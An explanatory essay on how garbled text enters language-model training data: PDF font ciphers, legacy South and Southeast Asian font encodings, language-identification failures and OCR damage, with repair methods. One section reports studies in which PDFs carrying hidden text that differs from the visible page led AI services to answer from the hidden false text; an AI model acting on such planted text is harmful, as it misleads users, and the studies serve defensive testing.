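The new numbers appear in strict order, so the font numbered its letters by first use. Words 3 and 7 differ only in their first code, as they would if one were capitalized, so they could be "Number" and "number". If so, code 5 is n, 8 is u, 9 is e and 12 is r. Word 1 becomes ?n??ue, which must be "Unique", and word 2 becomes ?e?eren?e, or "Reference". Working out the remaining letters gives "Unique Reference Number Local Authority Inspection number". Fifty-one letters were enough, with help from the heading and the surviving spaces. A long document would provide much more evidence, but a solver would have to start again with the next document.

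Some authors scramble a PDF's text deliberately. Spivey's *Obfuscated PDF* describes an experiment in making documents that look and print normally but are hard to copy from. The file stores the text in a substitution cipher, and a matching font draws the right letter for each wrong code, so anyone who copies a paragraph gets nonsense. Spivey regards this as a deterrent to casual plagiarism and not as real security, because a determined copier can retype the text, use OCR or break the cipher. A program that gathers text for a training corpus will collect the same nonsense if it relies on the stored codes.

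### Repairs and where they fail

Allison lists three signs that a PDF may need OCR: characters with no Unicode mapping, very little extracted text, and junk. Unmapped characters are easy to count, and Apache Tika's *Add per page unicode mapping stats to the metadata in the PDFParser* proposes recording their number on each page so that users can decide which pages to send to OCR. Unstructured's *fix*, a change to a document-processing library, treats text made of "(cid:" codes as invalid and replaces it with OCR output in one of the library's modes.

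Counting unmapped characters doesn't help when a map exists but is wrong, so software has to judge the text itself. One of Tika's modules guesses the language and counts how many words are missing from a list of the 20,000 most common ones. Shifted English would do very badly on this test, but so might a page of chemical names or a parts catalogue. Allison warns that there is no perfect way to identify junk.

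The cheapest repair is to find the offset and add it. Markey, Knoernschild and Keslin (2021), in *Text Extraction Heuristics*, a patent application from the legal-software company Relativity, do this without looking at the text at all. Leaving out some special cases, their method works as follows:

1. Measure the width of the glyph at each code. If it equals the font's default width, assume that the code is unused.
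2. Look for gaps among codes 4 to 31. If there are none, leave the font alone.
3. If there are gaps and code 3 is in use, assume that code 3 is the space and add 29 to every code.
4. If there are gaps and code 3 is not in use, but more than two of the others are, add 30.

The gaps are informative because PDFs often include only the glyphs a document needs. With an offset of 29, codes 4 to 31 stand for punctuation marks and digits, and most documents use only some of these. A font that numbers its letters by first use leaves no gaps, and Markey and colleagues say the offset will rarely apply to it.

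The method can confuse the two offsets. In a font with an offset of 30, code 3 is the exclamation mark. If the document contains one, the rules choose 29 because code 3 is in use. Every letter then comes out one place too early, so "the" becomes "sgd". Accented letters are also a problem because a fixed offset assumes that the font follows Unicode's order throughout. One document may contain several fonts, and a heading can come out correctly above a page of cipher, so the software has to check each font separately.

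Kim and colleagues use a database of fonts instead of assuming a fixed offset. If the PDF still gives the name of the font, their program looks up which character each glyph ID stands for, including accented letters. If the name is missing, it tries the fonts in the database and uses a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to check whether the resulting text looks natural. When the researchers deleted both the ToUnicode maps and the embedded fonts from their test files, the program recovered at least part of the content from 33.3% of them, with a character error rate of 4.8% in the recovered text. The test was fairly favourable, since the database's 40 fonts included every font in the test files. A database can't help with codes that a program assigned in order of first use, because no copy of that numbering exists outside the file. Text in PDFs from the macOS document editor could not be recovered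 once the maps were deleted.

OCR works in all of these cases because it reads the shapes of the characters and ignores their codes. Allison tried it on the 2002 workshop paper that pdftotext had turned into useless strings, and the result was slightly noisy but far more reasonable. However, OCR introduces recognition errors and takes time. In Liu and Ming's tests on academic papers, converting the pages to images and running OCR took more than 20 seconds per PDF on average.

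As a compromise, the developer in the 2017 thread suggested running OCR once on each glyph in the font and using the results to rebuild the missing map. Someone replied that the software would still have to detect when this was necessary. Kim and colleagues describe a 2018 system by Krutko and colleagues that recognizes individual glyphs in this way and uses a language model to choose between characters that look alike, such as capital I and lower-case l. Its error rates were 53% to 77% lower than those of Tesseract, a standard OCR program, and it was about 30 times faster. They also describe a method by Stefanovitch (2022) for endangered languages, in which a person types part of the visible text and the software matches it with the codes. Typing 4% to 5% of a document was enough to recover all of it.

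Nearly all of these methods require the PDF. Someone with only the extracted text has no glyphs to measure or recognize, but can still add 29 to each character code or try to solve the cipher from the language alone.

### When the page and its text disagree

The extracted text in the examples so far is obvious nonsense, but a PDF can also yield fluent text that differs from what the page shows, because the format doesn't require the two to match. Two 2026 studies tested what happens when someone exploits this to mislead AI systems.

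Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) created PDFs that looked normal to people but contained different text for software to extract. They tested six AI platforms and found that most of the systems relying on extracted text were vulnerable, while those using OCR were robust.

Liu and Ming tested 25 kinds of discrepancy, some of which involved hidden text or reading order rather than fonts. Each one misled at least one of 16 PDF tools. In March 2026, they sent documents to seven commercial AI services and asked for summaries or specific facts. Every service sometimes answered from text that wasn't visible on the page, and 12 to 21 of the 25 discrepancies succeeded, depending on the service. When the researchers ran the same tasks 1,260 times without the discrepancies, none of the answers contained the false information.

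The software that prepared the PDF for the model mattered more than the model itself. When Liu and Ming sent files to Gemini 3 through its API, 12 of the discrepancies worked. None worked in the Gemini web chat with documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, apparently because the service was reading images of the pages, but 21 of the 25 worked at 120 pages. Liu and Ming suggest that the service switches to text extraction for long documents to save money. It gave users no indication of the change.

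Both studies concern documents given to already trained models, and neither tested pretraining. But corpus builders who copy the text layer use the same kind of extraction, so they could collect the same false text. A filter for garbled text would probably miss it because it reads normally.

### How common the cipher is

Nobody appears to have published a count of font-ciphered text in an open training corpus. Searching for WKH and DQG, the shifted forms of "the" and "and", would be a reasonable start, although it would also find lessons on Caesar's cipher. Searching for "(cid:" would find output from pdfminer.six and similar tools, along with programmers' many questions about it. Text with a private key can't be found this way because it has no telltale word to search for.

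The closest available figures come from a scanner that Liu and Ming built to find PDFs whose structure could mislead a text extractor. It reported font-decoding problems in 12 of 5,000 PDFs from the web (0.24%) and in 6.81% of 4,722 academic papers. These warnings are about how the files store their fonts and don't establish that any text was extracted incorrectly, let alone as a shift cipher.

Some corpus builders do look for related damage. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus of web text in minority languages, relies on a language identifier trained to recognize six kinds of noise. These include two forms of mojibake and the gibberish in Latin letters that results from misread Arabic PDFs, but not English shifted by a font.

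## Burmese, Hindi and Tamil text stored in font-specific codes

Publishers in South and Southeast Asia deliberately stored text in a cipher similar to the one that the PDFs in the last section produced by accident. This was the easiest way to print their scripts before software commonly supported Unicode. A newspaper could install a font that drew Hindi characters in place of Latin letters. The typist pressed Latin keys and the computer stored Latin letters, but the page showed Hindi. Anyone who opened the text without the font saw only the Latin letters.

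*Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) describes the same practice for Ewe, a West African language, and reports that a wide variety of languages still use such fonts.

### One word, as stored and as meant

Kruti Dev is a common font of this kind for Devanagari, the script of Hindi. It stores the word हिन्दी ("Hindi") as `fgUnh`:

| Stored letter | f | g | U | n | h |
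|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound of the shape it draws | short i | h | n with no vowel | d | long i |

In the word हिन्दी (Hindi), the sign for the short i stands to the left of the h, although speakers pronounce it after the h. Kruti Dev stores the shapes in the order they appear on the page, so the i comes first. Unicode follows the order of speech and puts the h first. Unicode also uses six codes for the word where Kruti Dev uses five, because it stores the n separately from the virama, the sign that removes the n's vowel.

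Other fonts map letters to codes differently. The Tamil font Bamini stores தமிழ் ("Tamil") as `jkpo;`. The letter j stands for a t in Bamini and for an r in Kruti Dev.

Zawgyi, a font and encoding that people in Myanmar adopted widely, is harder to notice because it doesn't use Latin letters. It uses code points that Unicode reserves for Burmese, but gives some of them different meanings. Here is မြန်မာ ("Myanmar") in both systems:

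| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zawgyi | U+103B | U+1019 | U+1014 | U+1039 | U+1019 | U+102C |
| Unicode | U+1019 | U+103C | U+1014 | U+103A | U+1019 | U+102C |

The word begins with an m, U+1019, and a sign that wraps around it from the left. Zawgyi stores the sign before the m, under a code that means a different sign in Unicode. The fourth code is a small mark that silences the vowel of the n. Zawgyi uses U+1039 for this mark, but in Unicode that code makes software stack the next consonant underneath. All six codes in the Zawgyi version are valid Burmese characters, so a check for foreign letters or invalid bytes misses the corruption.

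### Why a fixed table nearly suffices

Every text in Kruti Dev uses the same codes, so a fixed table can do most of the conversion, but not one character at a time. Kruti Dev stores भारत ("India") as `Hkkjr`. The `H` draws a bh without its vertical stroke, the first `k` adds the stroke, and the second `k` is the long vowel a, which looks the same as the stroke. A converter therefore has to replace `Hk` before it replaces `k`.

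Conversion also has to change the order of the characters. In `fgUnh` the i moves past one consonant, but in `fLFkfr`, which is स्थिति ("situation"), the first i has to move past two. Other signs have to move toward the start of the word. धर्म ("dharma") is stored as `/keZ`, with the r at the end because it appears as a hook above the m, but Unicode stores the r before the m. *Syllable-based Neural Named Entity Recognition for Myanmar Language* (2019) points out that Unicode stores Burmese vowels after the consonant. One common vowel appears to the consonant's left on the page, so Burmese needs similar rules.

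Reordering can do harm if only part of a text needs it. *Agaram 2.5B*, which describes a Tamil model, reports that a swap meant to repair misordered vowel signs lowered the share of known words from 78.7% to 68.2%, because most of the affected documents were only partly misordered.

Mixed fonts cause a similar problem. A Hindi article may contain English names in an ordinary font, and plain text doesn't record where the font changes. A converter that applies the Kruti Dev table throughout would turn the English word "fun" into निद ("nid"). *Linguistic Resources for Bhojpuri, Magahi and Maithili* (2020) describes converting text in three languages of northern India from a proprietary encoding popular in desktop publishing. The mapping to Unicode wasn't straightforward, and the converter introduced extra punctuation, invalid characters and misspelled words, some of which remained after cleaning.

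Before converting Burmese text, software has to determine whether it is in Zawgyi or Unicode. Google's open-source library Myanmar Tools estimates the probability that a piece of text is in Zawgyi. *Exploring CTC Based End-to-End Techniques for Myanmar Speech Recognition* (2021) used it to find the Zawgyi strings in a set of mixed transcripts, then converted them. For *MADLAD-400*, a corpus of 419 languages, Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) converted whole documents if the detector's estimated probability of Zawgyi was above 50%. A forum page with posts in both encodings would presumably be partly wrong whether or not it was converted.

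Sometimes nobody knows which table to use. *Adapting the Tesseract Open-Source OCR Engine for Tamil and Sinhala Legacy Fonts* (Vasantharajan, Tharmalingam and Thayasiyam, 2021) reports that the Sri Lankan government's gazette for 2017 used more than 20 legacy fonts. PDFs of this kind often don't include the fonts, so an extractor would have to find each one elsewhere, and some are no longer maintained. Vasantharajan and colleagues used OCR instead, training Tesseract further on ten Tamil and ten Sinhala fonts and testing it on images of roughly 750 characters each. The average character error rate fell from 6.0% to 2.6% for Tamil and from 7.6% to 4.7% for Sinhala. After training, the rate was 2.4% for the Bamini font but still 11.1% for Tamilweb, with errors in two thirds of its words.

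### Why small languages suffer more

In a smaller language, text encoded for an old font may make up a good part of everything available, whereas a few thousand ciphered PDFs would hardly matter among billions of English documents. Kudugunta and colleagues write that a large fraction of the Myanmar-script text on the internet is in Zawgyi. *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission* (2019) reports that Burmese text from Common Crawl contained both Zawgyi and Unicode, and that the Zawgyi had to be converted before training. Community efforts, including Myanmar Tools and automatic conversion on Facebook, have since moved users towards Unicode, but *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) warns that some older text remains online and may end up in raw datasets.

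A single mistake can also affect all the text a developer has. For *Curated Datasets and Neural Models for Machine Translation of Informal Registers*, Lou, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2024) extracted 3,093 sentences in Mam, a Mayan language, from a PDF dictionary. The whole text had õ where the standard spelling is xh, and they noticed this only after comparing the text with other corpora.

Small languages also receive damaged text that was never theirs. Corpus builders sort web pages with a language identifier, a program that guesses the language of a text. Even a very accurate identifier can fail badly on a rare language, for a reason that Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, set out in a formula:

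share of the collected text that is correct = *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

Here *x* is the language's share of the web, *r* is the share of its pages that the identifier finds, and *f* is the share of all other pages that it wrongly accepts. Suppose a language has 10,000 pages on a web of 100 billion, and the identifier finds 99% of them and wrongly accepts 0.01% of the rest. It collects 9,900 correct pages and about 10 million wrong ones, so only 0.1% of the collection is in the right language. If the language made up 40% of the web, the same error rates would give a collection more than 99.9% correct.

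Language identifiers are especially likely to mislabel garbled text. Many of them classify text by short sequences of letters, and they assign a language even to gibberish. If the gibberish has letter sequences similar to those of one rare language, nearly all of it may be labeled as that language.

### What the corpus audits found

Caswell and colleagues saw this happen when they ran a language identifier covering 224 languages over about 100 billion documents. On clean test data, its median score was 96.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy and coverage, but most of the corpora it produced from the web were unusable. Speakers of 17 of the languages, or of close relatives, read samples of at least 100 sentences. For the median language, only 5.5% of the sentences were in that language.

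The kinds of noise they describe include misrendered PDFs and text in non-Unicode fonts. Using a simple test for telltale pairs of characters, they estimated that misrendered PDFs made up 90.8% of the text labeled as Varhadi, a language of central India, and 74.7% of the text labeled as Yucatec Maya.

Much of the false "Varhadi" corpus may have been recoverable by decoding its bytes as Windows-1251, an encoding for Cyrillic. If so, the repaired text could have been reassigned to the languages it came from. The telltale character pairs include åí, íè and ñò, which become ен, ни and ст in Windows-1251, all common in Russian. The published sample contains "îëàí Éàãóá", which becomes "олан Йагуб" and looks like Azerbaijani in Cyrillic letters.

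The evidence on fonts is weaker. Caswell and colleagues say that misrendered non-Unicode text made up most of what their crawl labeled as Aymara, an Andean language, and Turkmen, but they don't give percentages. Their Aymara sample begins "Orilyzewuhubys ukagupixog axiqyh". If y counts as a vowel, vowels and consonants alternate in all six words they print. A font that replaced the letters of a real language is unlikely to produce that pattern, so the sample may be machine-generated filler. Only 2.1% of the Aymara corpus was Aymara. A stronger language identifier, also trained on noisy web text, raised this share to 94.6% by discarding 98.1% of the corpus.

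Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, checked whether published corpora had the same problems. They recruited 51 volunteers to read about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. Fifteen collections contained no correct sentences, and in 87 less than half of the lines were usable. In mC4, the multilingual version of C4, the average language had 16.0% of its lines in the wrong language and 11.4% that weren't language at all. Weighting the languages by size reduces these figures to 2.3% and 5.0%, so figures for the dataset as a whole would have hidden how bad the small collections were. The volunteers had no separate label for font damage, so they could have marked it as either the wrong language or not language.

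Kreutzer and colleagues also offer some evidence of how poor text affects a model. For 21 languages, they compared the share of correct lines with the scores of a translation model trained on two of the audited datasets and similar data. The share of correct lines had a correlation of 0.44 with the scores, compared with 0.66 for the amount of data and 0.73 for the two multiplied together. This comparison covers every kind of bad text. None of these audits tested whether a model had learned to read a font's codes.

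For MADLAD-400, two people looked at 20 documents in each of 498 languages and dropped 79 languages. They recorded significant problems with viramas in eight languages. Stray spaces separated many of these signs from their consonants, so Kudugunta and colleagues deleted the spaces. The problem remained in Burmese and Mon, another language of Myanmar, which is how they found the Zawgyi text.

These audits cover crawls that ended in 2022 or earlier. Newer corpora look much cleaner, at least in Tamil. In September 2026, the Agaram team scored the Tamil parts of many public datasets for garbling. The score adds the share of unknown words, the share of very short fragments and twice the share of words with impossible spellings. The team counted documents scoring 0.45 or more as garbled. These made up 0.3% of FineWeb-2 and 0.4% of HPLT 3, two recent web corpora, but 24.4% of a collection of scanned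 books from the Internet Archive.

However, the score counts only words in Tamil script. A page in Bamini consists of Latin letters, so it would have no score, and a language identifier would probably not have labelled it Tamil. The figures may be low partly because these corpora left such pages out. GlotCC's identifier has labels for mojibake and misread Arabic PDFs, so some garbled text is not labelled as a real language, although this does not recover the text.

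### An audit of 13,701 Tamil PDFs

The Agaram team encountered the old fonts directly in books. For its first model, it collected PDFs from two Tamil libraries and wrote a script that sorted each file into one of four classes: a clean Tamil text layer, page images that needed OCR, a corrupt text layer, or too little Tamil to use automatically.

| Collection | PDFs | Clean text layer | Needed OCR | Remaining |
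|---|---|---|---|---|
| TamilBooksPDF | 4,062 | 1,220 | 2,302 | 540 |
| Tamil Digital Library, first folder | 1,586 | 394 | 1,124 | 68 |
| Tamil Digital Library, second download | 8,053 | 2,633 | 5,006 | 414 |

Of the 540 remaining files from TamilBooksPDF, 282 had corrupt text layers and 253 had too little Tamil, which leaves five unexplained. The corrupt files are 7% of the collection, but most of the other files had no text. Among files with either a clean or a corrupt text layer, nearly one in five was corrupt.

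Even this may be an undercount, because a book whose Tamil is stored in Latin codes can appear to contain no Tamil. The text extracted from a 225-page textbook of spoken Tamil had 320,902 characters, none of them in Tamil script. The book's Tamil was either romanized or in an old font encoding.

For the second model, the team used OCR to replace damaged text layers. One batch included 404 library books whose text was missing or in old font encodings. In a trial on 30 pages, OCR produced text that read cleanly from the pages with corrupt layers, but the team had no correct version to check it against. The team then removed an old copy of a book if at least half of its five-word sequences also appeared in the new OCR pages and its spelling or font codes were visibly broken.

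Some garbled text still passed the filters. A coding agent reviewed the assembled corpus four times by reading documents from it. In the first review, it found gibberish from old fonts in the Tamil sources, and the team added filters for script and junk. In the second, it found that the new Tamil filter was rejecting readable Tamil while letting other scripts through. In the third, it found more font-damaged Tamil, and the team tightened its font check. After the fourth, corrupted text and leftover encoded files together made up about 0.011% of the training tokens, or some 5.5 million of 50 billion.

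Damaged text also got into the test data. To decide how much of the corpus should be Tamil, the team trained small models on mixtures with 50%, 65% and 80% Tamil and measured how well they predicted four kinds of unseen Tamil text. The team later discovered that the "literary" sample consisted of font-damaged text. With the 65% mixture, the average loss per token was 6.59 nats on this sample and 4.87 nats on formal prose (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

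The mistake probably didn't change the decision. With the damaged sample included, going from 65% to 80% Tamil improved the average Tamil score by 0.036. Without it, the improvement was 0.042, still far smaller than the 0.152 by which English got worse.

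## What scanned books cost the models trained on them

Many of the Tamil books in the last section had text that a table could have decoded, but older English books existed only on paper until someone scanned them. A language model can learn from them only through OCR or through people who retype them.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured how much worse models learn from OCR text. Talkie is a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its makers wanted a model with no knowledge of later events, partly to test whether it could anticipate them.

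The experiment compared models trained on different transcriptions of the same texts. The models were compared at equal training compute (the number of arithmetic operations), and the results were averaged over 63 evaluations.

| Training text | Average learning efficiency |
|---|---|
| Conventional OCR | 30% |
| The same OCR after simple cleaning | 68% |
| Human transcription | 100% |

The cleaning used regular expressions, which find text matching a pattern and replace or delete it. These simple rules recovered more than half of the loss.

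### What "learning efficiency" could mean

The announcement describes the 30% as a model's performance for a given amount of compute, relative to that of a model trained on human transcriptions. It gives no formula, and the possible formulas lead to quite different conclusions.

A plain ratio of scores would make little sense on some common tests. Guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions gets 25% right. If the model trained on human transcriptions scored 50%, then 30% of its score would be 15%, well below guessing. Comparing only the improvement over guessing would make more sense. The model trained on raw OCR would then score 32.5% and the one trained on cleaned OCR 42%.

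"Efficiency" could also refer to compute. A model trained on raw OCR text would then need about 3.3 times as much compute to match one trained on human transcriptions, or 1.5 times as much if the OCR text were cleaned. That would be a smaller problem, since a developer with enough text could make up the difference by training for longer.

Levine and colleagues don't report which OCR software they used or how many errors it made, so their result can't be used to predict the loss for a corpus with a known error rate. They also don't report the size of the test models, the cleaning rules, the list of evaluations or the variation between training runs. Human transcribers usually skip running headers, page numbers and library stamps, so some of the loss may come from this extra text rather than from misread letters. The announcement promised more detail in the following months and, if possible,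 a larger model by the summer of 2026. Neither appears to have come out by early December.

### Why misread text is expensive

The announcement includes a badly scanned passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. Baum's book describes people in clothing "of a lovely emerald-green color" who "wore peaked hats like those of the Munchkins". The OCR turned the first phrase into `of a l^^ely e^merald ^reen coloi` and the end of the second into `like tho%^f ,^0 Munchkins`.

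Damage of this kind makes a text longer for the model. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, separates letters from punctuation before it merges anything, so a stray mark inside a word always splits it. The table shows the fewest tokens into which that tokenizer could cut three parts of these phrases. (Talkie's own tokenizer may behave differently.)

| Printed text | Tokens at best | OCR text | Tokens at best |
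|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | `lovely` | `l^^ely` | `l` `^^` `ely` |
| emerald-green | `emerald` `-` `green` | `e^merald ^reen` | `e` `^` `merald` `^` `reen` |
| those of | `those` `of` | `tho%^f` | `tho` `%^` `f` |

Six tokens become at least eleven, and the tokenizer may well split fragments such as `merald` further. Training compute grows with the number of tokens, so a model with a fixed amount of compute trains on less of a damaged book than of a clean one. Most scanned lines are much less damaged than these, so the effect on them is smaller.

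The model also learns less from the fragments. In clean text, every sentence about grass, envy or emeralds adds to what the model learns about one token for "green". In OCR text, some of those sentences contain `^reen` and others might contain "grecn" or "gieen", and each spelling has its own tokens and only a few examples. Replacing one letter of "green" with another can produce 125 different misspellings.

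OCR makes some mistakes far more often than others. A historical sample in *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025) has "pi&ure" for "picture", probably because the printer used a joined c and t that the software misread as an ampersand. If the software makes this mistake regularly, a model can learn the pattern, and a cleaning rule can undo it.

Errors in names make it harder for a model to connect distant parts of a text. A model can use an earlier passage about a character to predict her name and what she will do. The Oz scan has `Dor(|tliy` for Dorothy, which gives the model little to match with her other appearances.

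Some words are missing from the OCR. In the book, the Scarecrow remarks that everything here is green, whereas among the Munchkins blue was the favorite color. In the OCR, "green here" became `ere`, and the text jumps from `Mui` to `^l^avorite color`, so both colors are lost. A cleaning rule can delete the carets but cannot restore the missing words. Losses like this may be one reason cleaned OCR reached only 68%, although Levine and colleagues did not test how much each kind of damage contributes.

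### What OCR did to smaller models

Todorov and Colavizza (2022), in *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, had already compared models trained on OCR with models trained on corrected versions of the same documents. Their corpora were tiny by today's standards, and in two of the four languages the OCR was very poor:

| Language | Millions of characters | Character error rate | Word error rate |
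|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10.6 | 6.4% | 19.3% |
| English | 6.6 | 7.5% | 14.6% |
| German | 15.9 | 24.0% | 81.3% |
| Dutch | 0.7 | 28.6% | 53.6% |

Words with similar uses tend to have vectors that point in similar directions, so Todorov and Colavizza asked whether a word had the same neighbors in both models. They listed its *k* nearest words in each and calculated

overlap = number of words on both lists / *k*

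If two lists of a word's ten nearest neighbors share five words, their overlap is 50%. In French, the best models had an overlap above 80% when the lists covered the nearest 5% of the vocabulary. In German, the lists had to cover 55% of the vocabulary to reach that level, and two random lists of that length would share about 55% of their words.

The comparison included only words that occurred at least five times in both versions of a corpus, which excluded rare words and most misspellings. It therefore shows that OCR errors changed what the models learned about words that often survived intact. Todorov and Colavizza don't report how much two models trained on the same clean text would have differed, so some of the divergence may not be due to OCR errors.

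BERT, the model in the study closest in design to today's language models, generally diverged more than much simpler methods, but it had 108 million parameters and at most 16 million characters to learn from. On the German corpus, which was the largest and one of the worst scanned, BERT and its smaller relative ALBERT did best. The study is better evidence that OCR damage affects what models learn than of which models it affects least.

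The English error rates also suggest that the mistakes were unevenly distributed. If 7.5% of characters had been wrong at random, about a third of five-letter words would have contained an error, more than twice the actual word error rate. Some passages or documents must have been much worse than others, so a developer can gain a good deal by finding and excluding the worst ones.

### Cleaning books without redoing the OCR

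Both talkie and a similar model called TypewriterLM draw on Institutional Books, a collection of 983,004 volumes from Harvard Library that Google digitized. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, cleaned the whole collection without going back to the page images. Their program removed a great deal of material that belongs to the printed page and interrupts the text:

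| Removed from the text | Number |
|---|---|
| Hyphens at line ends | 2.32 billion |
| Page numbers | 434 million |
| Running header and footer lines | 273 million |
| Duplicate pages | 2 million |

A simple way to handle hyphens at line ends is to join the two halves of every broken word, which works for "informa-tion" but ruins "mother-in-law". The program instead compared three options using the letter sequences common in the book and in its language. It joined the halves in about 89% of cases, kept the hyphen in 7%, and kept the hyphen with a space after it in 4%. If those choices were correct, always joining the halves would have worked in most cases but caused nearly 300 million errors.

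A sensible rule can also delete real content. The program treated short numeric lines near the top or bottom of a page as page numbers. On average it removed about one such line per page, but in *The American ready reckoner*, a book full of multiplication tables, it removed 8.7 per page. The OCR had placed each table cell on its own line, so the answers looked like page numbers.

To help users find garbled passages, Lowry-Duda and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen3 0.6B, score nearly all of the 1.4 billion paragraphs, which took about 2,000 hours on graphics processors. The score is the model's total prediction penalty in bits, divided by the paragraph's length in bytes. The median was 1.51, and the lowest score, 0.03, went to a column from a patent index that repeats "General Electric Company." Most of the text in the highest-scoring paragraphs was garbled. Mathematics and rare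 languages also get high scores, so Lowry-Duda and colleagues advise against using a single cut-off for all books. Their ready-filtered version drops the most and least predictable tenth of the paragraphs within each volume.

TypewriterLM shows what stricter cleaning looks like. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus that ends in 1913, nearly 98% of it from the Harvard books. Their main steps against scanning damage were as follows:

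1. Keep a Harvard book only if its OCR quality score is above 92, both before and after the collection's own text processing. Keep a page from the British Library's books only if its score is above 80.
2. Discard paragraphs of fewer than 100 characters in the Harvard books, and fragments with a high share of capitals or symbols.
3. Rejoin words that the OCR split at the end of a line or column.
4. Remove ownership stamps, library mottoes, catalogue numbers and notes about donors.

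About 54 billion tokens remained, and the model went through them roughly 2.6 times.

The fourth step deals with text that the OCR may have read perfectly. An earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produced the words "Digitized by Google", which come from the scans. In the Harvard collection, two variants of a library notice about a fine of five cents a day for late books occurred 40,128 times, always as the last paragraph of a volume, until Lowry-Duda and colleagues deleted them. A character error rate would not reveal either problem, since the words are on the scanned page.

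Luo and colleagues didn't train a second model on uncleaned text, so the benefit of their cleaning is unknown. Comparisons with other models don't reveal it either. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, TypewriterLM scored 36.1% and talkie 49.8%. GPT-2 XL, which was trained on web pages, scored 48.8% with only 1.55 billion parameters. The gap may reflect the test's modern English as well as the scans. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable questions in older prose, GPT-2 XL's score fell from 48.2% to 41.2%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%.

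Levine and colleagues had the same difficulty with talkie. They trained a "modern twin" with the same design and compute on web text, and it did better than talkie on average. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. They suspect that poor OCR and the different subject matter explain some of the remaining gap, but comparing the two models can't separate these effects. Only the experiment with several transcriptions of the same texts isolates the effect of transcription.

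### Transcribing the pages again

Newer OCR often relies on vision-language models, which take an image of the page and generate its text. Levine and colleagues found them more accurate than conventional OCR but prone to inserting modern facts into old documents. This is probably because the models also predict which words should come next. Where the print is faint, they can fill the gap with something plausible from their training text, most of which is modern.

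If a transcriber inserts a modern fact into an old book, the error is worse than a misspelling for a model meant to contain no information from after 1930. It would also be hard to detect. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, which its makers attribute to modern text that got past their filters. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a probable source in a long-running congressional journal, which their filter had dated to 1789, the year of its first volume. A developer can find such a mistake by checking the dates. But a book from 1890 with an inserted modern fact still has the correct date, so the developer would have to compare the text with the page image to find the error.

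In August 2026, FineBooks, a collaboration between the AI platform Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, published a test of how well open models read old books. The test uses 2,165 pages from six natural-history volumes of the 18th and 19th centuries, in English, French, German and Latin. Experts had transcribed the pages years earlier for a European digitization program. Majstorovic and van Strien report results for 14 models in *FineBooks*. The best, dots.mocr, read 97.6% of the text correctly, and several others came close. The cost ranged from a few cents to a few dollars per thousand pages. At one dollar per thousand, transcribing all 386 million pages of the Harvard collection again would cost about $386,000.

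The ranking is less certain than the percentages suggest. The test's many pages come from only six books, and FineBooks' *BHL OCR Leaderboard* says that differences between models are within the noise when their margins of error overlap. The test covers only roman type. German Fraktur, handwriting, newspapers and non-Latin scripts would be harder, and the Harvard collection spans about 250 languages.

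The 97.6% is also a score for reading, which ignores some differences in spelling. The leaderboard gives a line of Latin from 1708 as an example:

| Scoring | Correct text |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic (as printed) | clara intra Philoſophiæ Thalamos admiſsâ luce |
| Reading | clara intra philosophiæ thalamos admissâ luce |

If a model copies the line perfectly except for replacing both long s's with modern ones, it has no errors by the reading score, but 2 of 45 characters are wrong by the diplomatic score, an error rate of 4.4%. Majstorovic and van Strien report that models often modernize the long s and joined letters. They consider current models generally good enough to improve training corpora but inadequate for scholarly transcription. Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026) also says that OCR output intended for training language models is often of little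 use in the humanities.

Modernized letters may even help a general-purpose model, because they turn two spellings of a word into one, but they remove some of what a model meant to represent 1708 was supposed to learn. Invented text is harmful in both cases, and the leaderboard shows that some models with good overall accuracy still make up text on nearly empty pages.

Specialized training can make transcription more accurate. *Churro* (2025) presents a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on historical documents. It scored 82.3% on printed pages and 70.1% on handwriting, beating every open and commercial vision-language model in the comparison by at least 1.4% and 6.5% respectively. Levine and colleagues are building their own "vintage" OCR system to retranscribe talkie's corpus. FineBooks plans to redo the OCR for about 200,000 public-domain items from the Biodiversity Heritage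 Library and publish the text.

### Correcting OCR with a language model

A language model can also correct the existing text without going back to the scans. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* tested this on English and Finnish, mainly with open models because commercial ones would cost too much for large collections. In English, the best open model, Llama 3.1 70B, lowered the character error rate by 38.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o lowered it by 58.1%. A text with 4% of its characters wrong would still have 2.5% wrong after correction by Llama, or 1.7% after correction by GPT-4o. The paper reports no practically useful result in Finnish.

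How the text is divided also affects correction, because a corrector, like a human reader, relies on context to guess a damaged word. The models did notably worse on very short segments. They also did worse near segment boundaries, where some of the surrounding text was missing.

Training a model to correct OCR errors requires pairs of damaged and correct text, which are scarce. Bourne (2024), in *Scrambled text*, had a language model write new text and then corrupted it at random, character by character, to imitate OCR. Training on these pairs significantly improved a model's ability to correct real errors. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PreP-OCR*, also used artificial examples but began with the image. One model restores the degraded page before OCR, and a second corrects the resulting text. The second model reads bytes instead of larger tokens, which should help with strange spellings,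 since "green" and `^reen` differ in only one byte.

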